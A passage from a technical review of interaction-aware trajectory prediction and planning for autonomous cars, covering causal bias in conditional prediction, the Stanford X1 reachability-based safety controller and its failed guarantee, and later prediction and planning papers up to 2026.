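Applying this one step at a time makes the human's third future action depend on the robot's first three actions but not on later ones. But the network receives all 15 robot actions at once, so its prediction of the human's third action can depend on the robot's fifteenth.

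Schmerling and colleagues considered whether the human could know the robot's next action in advance. They argue that including that action should make little difference if the two drivers' actions at that step are independent. This is reasonable for a step of 0.1 seconds, since nobody reacts that fast. Over 1.5 seconds, a partner has time to see the other driver yield and respond, so the actions are no longer independent.

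The network's input includes the interaction history, which limits the bias. If the driver was visibly yielding before the moment of prediction, the network can account for this directly. The remaining bias comes from yields that begin within the next 1.5 seconds and from cues that the recordings do not contain.

Predicting one road user's future from another's became a separate research task. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 19 million real driving scenarios. Giving it one car's true future path reduced its average error in predicting another car's path by about 10%. The first path therefore carries information about the second, but this doesn't show that one driver influenced the other. In one of their examples, two cars in parallel lanes slow down together because a traffic light has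 changed. Tolstaya and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish correlation from causation. They suggest checking whether a plan is likely under the model before relying on the predicted response to it.

Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, showed that the confusion could be dangerous. They simulated a human-driven car and a robot car, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human-driven car starts at 8 m/s and the robot at 5 m/s, so the human would normally go first, but the robot accelerates hard, up to 10 m/s. Tang and colleagues estimated the human's response from simulations in which both cars reacted to each other as human drivers would. Conditional on the robot's acceleration, the human always yielded and the cars never collided. When the robot was forced to accelerate regardless of what the human did, the human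 sometimes did not yield, and otherwise often braked much later than in the conditional prediction.

They then looked for the same fault in Trajectron++, the later Stanford model, using real driving data. They divided the robot's next 6 seconds of actions into three 2-second parts and measured how much each part improved the prediction of other road users' first 2 seconds. The robot's actions after 2 seconds cannot affect what others do before then, so only the first part should help. But the other two parts each helped about a third as much as the first.

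The contributions averaged only a few thousandths of a metre in position error. Tang and colleagues expect the bias to matter mainly in highly interactive encounters, which make up a small share of ordinary driving. Every traffic-weaving encounter is highly interactive, but nobody has run their test on the 2018 network.

They fix this by hiding the robot's future from the part of the network that sets the probabilities of *z*, and by feeding it to the decoder only one step at a time. With this change, the later parts contributed almost nothing. Errors in distance stayed about the same, but the improvement in log-likelihood from knowing the robot's future shrank by about two-thirds. A comparison by likelihood would therefore favour the faulty version. Schmerling and colleagues compared their own models by likelihood, so they could not have detected the problem from their scores.

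The 2018 network would need a further change, because the encoder's summary also carries the robot's whole plan into the decoder. The drawback of this remedy is that the plan could no longer alter the probabilities of broad behaviours such as braking, and the decoder would have to produce the human's entire reaction step by step.

*MotionLM* uses no latent variable and predicts all road users together, with each responding only to what the others have already done. But Seff and colleagues caution that correct time order does not make the learned correlations causal. If two drivers respond to something outside the data, such as a gesture, the model can still treat one driver's action as the cause of the other's. Tang and colleagues add that even a model with the right time order may be wrong when a planner tries plans unlike any in the recordings.

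Results from a recent planner also suggest that time order isn't enough. The planner in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) samples several responses to each candidate plan, as the 2018 planner does, but with a step-by-step predictor. It had no collisions in 20 simulated on-ramp merges. Three simplified versions that also took the robot's plan into account collided in 15% to 25% of runs because they overestimated how readily other cars would yield. All four used the same predictor, so its time order cannot explain the difference. One of the simplified versions considered only the most likely response to each plan and collided in 20% of runs, which supports planning around several responses. With only 20 runs, though, a planner that never collided could still have a true collision rate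 of up to about 14%.

In their 2020 tutorial, Ivanovic and colleagues in the Stanford group acknowledge that the causal problem is "ubiquitous" among models of this kind that learn from recorded data. To reduce the harm, they point to a safety controller beneath the planner and to collecting data in a way that separates cause from correlation. A driving simulator is well suited to collecting such data. Researchers could choose one car's manoeuvres at random, so that the manoeuvres don't depend on what the other driver is about to do. They could then compare how often people yield with how often the network predicted they would.

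## From the simulator to a test car and to later research

In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks*, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2018) moved the planner from the simulator to X1, a full-size Stanford research car that a computer can steer, accelerate and brake. Leung and colleagues added a road boundary and more comparisons in an extended version. Both versions use a second layer of software beneath the planner to prevent collisions.

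### Why the planner needed a safety layer

On X1, the planner still updates its plan about three times a second, so at 8 m/s the car can travel about 2.7 metres before the plan responds to a swerve. Faster planning alone would not make the car safe, because the planner weighs collision risk against other objectives and relies on a network that may underestimate how likely rare, dangerous actions are. Leung and colleagues therefore wanted a safety rule that does not depend on the network's predictions.

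One option is to keep the robot out of the forward reachable set, which is everywhere the human's car could go. This set grows quickly. If a driver can speed up or brake at 4 m/s², the car's possible positions along the road span 4 metres after one second and 36 metres after three. A robot that avoided all of them could hardly swap lanes with a car beside it. The method is too cautious because it doesn't account for the robot's ability to react once the human moves.

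The backward reachable set takes these reactions into account. It contains the states from which the worst actions of the other car could force a collision whatever the robot does:

𝒜 = { *x* : for some human policy, every robot policy leads to a collision }

Here *x* consists of seven numbers that describe the cars' relative position and heading, their speeds and how fast the robot is turning. For example, the set can include a state in which the robot is close behind the human and travelling faster, because the human might brake too suddenly for the robot to avoid a collision.

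A value function *V*(*x*) measures how far a state is from this set. Roughly, it is the smallest gap in metres between the two cars if the human tried as hard as possible to cause a collision and the robot tried as hard as possible to avoid one. Zero means that the cars would touch, and a negative value means that they would overlap, by 30 centimetres at *V* = −0.3, for example. The backward reachable set therefore consists of all states where *V* ≤ 0.

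Leung and colleagues computed *V* by working backwards in time from the states in which the cars overlap, pairing the robot's best action with the human's worst at each step. The calculation took about 70 hours on a grid of about 10 million states. The car stores the results in a table and looks them up almost instantly while driving. The calculation assumes that both cars have the same limits on power, steering and grip, since a faster human-driven car could eventually catch the robot from almost anywhere.

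### Following the plan while keeping *V* from falling

The safety layer is a controller that runs 100 times a second. It normally chooses the steering and tyre forces that follow the planner's path most closely without abrupt changes. When *V* drops to 0.05 or below, it also requires the robot's action *u*_R to satisfy

min over *u*_H of ∇*V*(*x*)ᵀ *f*(*x*, *u*_R, *u*_H) ≥ 0

The function *f* gives the rate at which the relative state changes, and ∇*V* gives the effect of each change on *V*. Their product is therefore the rate of change of *V*, and the condition means *V* must not fall even if the human takes the worst possible action, *u*_H.

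Earlier controllers of this kind usually switched to the single action that raises *V* fastest, ignoring the plan. Leung and colleagues noticed that many other actions also keep *V* from falling, and their controller picks the one that best fits the plan. Following the plan matters in traffic weaving because the robot may need to move slightly towards the other car to signal a lane change.

The controller has to produce an answer every 0.01 seconds, so Leung and colleagues let it break the condition, at a high penalty, when it would otherwise find no solution. They also replaced the condition with a linear approximation to make the calculation fast enough.

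### Planning with hindsight

Leung and colleagues also changed how the planner scores its options. They replaced the original rule, which ignores the robot's ability to react later, with hindsight optimisation, which in its general form scores only the first action and lets the rest of the plan differ between the sampled human responses:

- Original rule: min over *u*₁, …, *u*_K of E[cost]
- Hindsight optimisation: min over *u*₁ of E[ min over *u*₂, …, *u*_K of cost ]

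Suppose the human is equally likely to yield or push on. The robot can brake now, at a cost of 200, or hold its speed and choose later. Holding speed and then accelerating costs 100 if the human yields and 1,000 if not. Holding speed and then braking costs 400 if the human yields and 100 if not. These two sequences cost 550 and 250 on average, so the original rule has the robot brake now. Hindsight optimisation pairs each human response with the better continuation, which brings the cost of holding speed to 100 in either case, so the robot waits.

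The stated purpose of the change was to encourage the robot to seek information about the human's intentions, but the formula does this only indirectly. It assumes that the robot will know the human's response after any first action, even one that reveals nothing. It therefore favors actions that keep the robot's options open, but assigns no extra value to a nudge that would make the human's intentions clearer. Leung and colleagues describe the change in one sentence and don't compare the two rules, so its effect on the driving is unknown.

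### The tests on X1

For safety, the first human-driven car was a virtual one that a person steered with a joystick. X1 drove on a real track and received perfect information about the virtual car's position and speed. Leung and colleagues reduced the average speed from about 28 m/s to about 8 m/s (18 mph), partly by subtracting the same amount from both cars' speeds. This preserved much of the relative motion between the cars, but the tests provide little evidence of how the real car would handle an emergency at highway speed.

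The human drivers deliberately drove carelessly and swerved towards X1. Leung and colleagues compared three controllers:

| Controller | When *V* gets close to zero | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking only | Keeps following the plan | Did not react to the swerve |
| Switching | Takes the action that raises *V* fastest | Braked hard and swerved far out of its lane |
| New controller | Follows the plan as closely as the safety condition allows | Braked and swerved less than the switching controller |

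The most detailed comparison is partly simulated. X1 drove each encounter with one controller, and software computed what the other controllers would have done from the moment *V* first fell to 0.05. The software kept the planner's path fixed, although the real planner would have updated it.

Leung and colleagues also drove several trials on X1 with each controller. They measured safety by how far and for how long *V* was negative, and efficiency by how little the car accelerated, braked or turned:

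safety = ∫ min(*V*, 0) d*t*

efficiency = 1 − (average acceleration in any direction) / *g*

The new controller was almost as safe as the switching controller and almost as efficient as tracking alone. However, this measure of safety comes from the same *V* that both safety controllers use, so any error in *V* also affects the comparison.

A separate simulation showed why the controller considers every possible human action. Leung and colleagues compared it with a simpler controller that assumed the human's car would keep its current speed and heading. When the human curved into the robot's lane, the new controller avoided a collision, but the simpler one steered the robot into a position where a collision was unavoidable.

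The second kind of human-driven car was a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled model, which drove at about 4 m/s. X1 had to track it with laser sensors and estimate its motion, so this was a first test with imperfect information. In the example Leung and colleagues show, the model car nudged towards X1, which swerved gently out of the way. They call these results preliminary, and no one drove a second full-size car in either set of tests.

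### Why the guarantee failed

In theory, *V* should never have fallen below zero under either safety controller, but it did in every case, both on the track and in simulation. In one encounter, it fell from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. A negative value meant that a driver trying to cause a collision could have forced one, not that the cars had collided.

The main cause was that the calculation of *V* assumed the robot could turn its wheels to any angle instantly, whereas X1 takes about 2 seconds to turn them from full lock on one side to the other. The stored table therefore listed some states as safe when the real car could not turn fast enough to escape. Leung and colleagues suspect that the coarse grid, with points 2.5 metres apart along the road, also contributed.

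Starting the safety condition earlier would not fix this. *V* is only about 0.5 when the two cars start side by side at 8 m/s. With a threshold high enough to give the steering time to respond, the condition would be active from the start and would push the robot out of its lane, even with a careful human driver.

The table was also too cautious in assuming that the human's car could change the curvature of its path instantly. In simulation, a human's car that stayed in its lane but slightly off-centre could make the robot swerve.

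A more accurate model would include how fast each car can change its steering, which adds one or two numbers to the state. With nine grid points for each added number, the table would grow from 10 million states to about 90 million with one or 800 million with two. Even if computing time grew only in proportion, the 70-hour computation would take about 26 days or nearly eight months.

The controller also swerved off the road in some tests, because its original calculation didn't include the road's edge. Leung and colleagues tried two remedies in simulation. When they calculated a second reachable set for a wall, the robot reacted at the last moment, braked almost to a stop and then steered as sharply as it could. It drove much more smoothly when the controller kept its whole planned path clear of the wall. They concluded that reachability suits unpredictable drivers and ordinary path planning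 suits fixed obstacles.

### From two cars to many road users

The X1 tests involved a single human driver, but other work in the Stanford group extended the prediction model to many people. In *Generative Modeling of Multimodal Multi-Human Behavior*, Ivanovic, Schmerling and colleagues (2018) applied it to professional basketball, where ten players react to one another. They kept the CVAE and added a graph in which each player is a node and edges link players who are close together. Players of the same type share network weights, so the model can handle a varying number of people.

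They trained it on 97 stretches of play and held back another 10 for validation. The model predicted 0.6 seconds ahead, and they scored it by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| No latent variable, one bell curve per step | 554.24 |
| Latent variable only | 263.67 |
| Mixture of bell curves only | −12.30 |
| Both | −19.00 |

As with the weaving data, the mixtures accounted for most of the improvement and the latent variable added a little more. The scores support multimodal prediction, but they don't measure whether it would help a robot act better.

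*The Trajectron* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2018) presents a model that handles people entering and leaving the scene. The model gradually strengthens or weakens the links between people, so someone who repeatedly moves in and out of sensor range does not disrupt the predictions. It outperformed earlier methods on two standard pedestrian datasets with 1,536 people in total. But its input contains only past movements, so a planner cannot use it to compare different robot actions.

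Trajectron++, which Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues published in 2020, restored the robot's plan as an optional input. It also added maps and models of how different kinds of road user can move. Tang and colleagues tested this version for causal errors.

Researchers have since largely moved from LSTM-based models to transformers, which can relate every part of a scene's history to every other part, and to diffusion models, which turn random noise into a prediction in small steps. Leung's group used a transformer in one of the two 2026 papers below and a diffusion model in the other.

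### Leung's research in 2026

Both papers cite the 2018 study and continue parts of it. The first addresses how to protect people without preparing for the worst action at every moment, a problem X1's controller left unsolved.

Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, replace the worst case with a safety margin based on how wrong the predictions tend to be. Their robot moves among pedestrians and tries to stay at least 1 metre from each. For each nearby person, let *h* = (distance)² − 1. Leaving out an allowance for the time steps, the safety filter permits an action only if

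d*h*/d*t* + *h* ≥ *λ*

With *λ* = 0, *h* can fall by up to 3 per second when a person is 2 metres away, but by only 0.21 per second at 1.1 metres, so the robot has to approach more slowly as it gets closer. The left-hand side depends on what the person does next, which the robot can only predict. The margin *λ* allows for errors in that prediction.

Gonzales and colleagues choose this margin with a statistical method called conformal risk control. They simulate many encounters and compare the predicted value of the left-hand side with the true one. They then find the smallest *λ* that keeps the average amount by which the error exceeds *λ* below a limit, with a correction for the limited data. A small network learns to estimate the right *λ* from the current situation, so the robot is more cautious when people are harder to predict.

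In simulated crowds, the robot collided in 3.0% of runs and reached its goal in 84.8% when it used an adaptive margin. With a standard filter that ignores the uncertainty, it collided in 38.8% of runs and reached its goal in 96.4%. With a fixed margin, it collided in 10.2% and reached its goal in 31.6%.

The robot still missed its target of 99% safety. Gonzales and colleagues attribute this to errors in the network that estimates *λ*. Another possible reason is that their algorithm, as described, omits a margin that their theorem requires. With their error limit of 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires adding at least 1 to *λ*. The theorem also covers only one time step at a time. If each of 80 steps had an independent 1% chance of a violation, 55% of runs would contain at least one.

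The paper cites the 2018 study as a way to make predictions depend on the robot's actions. The paper's own predictor does not do this because the pedestrian recordings contain no robots, so its predictions cannot account for the fact that people might step aside for the robot.

In the second paper, *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026), Remy, Chang and Leung aim to learn how people divide the effort of avoiding a collision. They write that they are "not presenting a methodology for trajectory forecasting". In *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (2024), Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung had already built a version that gave a single answer for each situation, and they named a multimodal version as future work.

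In the new model, each driver *i* has a desired acceleration *u*ᵢᵈᵉˢ and a weight *γ*ᵢ. Apart from some smaller terms, the drivers' actual accelerations are those that minimise

Σ *γ*ᵢ ‖*u*ᵢ − *u*ᵢᵈᵉˢ‖²

while keeping every pair of cars safe. A driver with a high weight gives up little. If two drivers must reduce their accelerations by 3 m/s² between them and have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first gives up 0.6 m/s² and the second 2.4.

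These weights can't be observed in recorded traffic, so a transformer-based CVAE generates them and an optimiser converts them into accelerations. Training compares those accelerations with what the drivers did. The data came from five minutes of traffic at one intersection. In one example, the model assigned more responsibility to a car that arrived late than to one that was already waiting, as most people would expect.

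This interpretation reduces accuracy. Over one second, the versions of the model missed by more than 1 metre in about 9% to 10% of cases, compared with 1.27% when the same network predicted accelerations directly and 49.3% for predictions that assumed all drivers did what they wanted. The method is also slow. Remy and colleagues report 0.46 seconds for 32 samples with up to six cars, whereas the 2018 planner drew about 3,000 times as many samples for a single driver in roughly half the time.

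Unlike the 2018 framework, the responsibility model assumes that drivers have a specific goal, in this case driving at 10 m/s, and depart from it only for safety. This brings back some of the structure that the earlier study avoided, but it lets the model explain who gives way.

### A similar planner from another group

In *INTERACT*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the German company Bosch, also predict how others will respond to each of the robot's options. They do not cite the 2018 study, but they do cite two later planners that Pavone co-wrote, so there may be an indirect link.

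The INTERACT planner starts with five distinct manoeuvres, called anchors, such as changing lanes early or staying in the lane at a lower speed. A transformer predicts how the surrounding traffic would respond to each. The transformer receives the robot's movements one step at a time, whereas the 2018 network received them all at once.

The planner then improves each of the five anchors by trying 24 variations in each of 10 rounds, or 1,200 variations in total, without running the predictor again. Distelzweig and colleagues assume that people respond to the general intention behind a manoeuvre, so a small change to the path should not alter the response. A penalty keeps each variation close to its anchor, where this assumption is more plausible. Their timings add up to about 0.24 seconds per plan if all the anchors run in parallel. The 2018 planner took about as long, but the newer planner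 plans 4 seconds ahead in traffic with many vehicles.

INTERACT scored 94.65 out of 100 on Dynamic-10, a set of 200 simulated scenarios with interacting traffic. The score combines safety, progress and comfort. The best earlier planner in the comparison, which assumed that other cars would keep a constant velocity, scored 91.50.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested how much the robot's plan matters to the predictions by removing it from the predictor's input. The score fell by 4.36 points in lane-change scenarios, mostly because the robot made less progress, but rose by 0.14 points on a broader set of difficult scenarios. Predicting responses to the robot's plan therefore seems to help mainly where the robot needs others to make room, as in traffic weaving. However, the lane-change set had only 30 scenarios, so a few could account for much of the drop.

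INTERACT also leaves out a central part of the 2018 design, which averaged the cost of each robot manoeuvre over many predicted responses. INTERACT considers several manoeuvres but predicts only one response to each. If a driver might either yield or keep going when the robot starts to merge, INTERACT refines its merge against whichever response the predictor produced.
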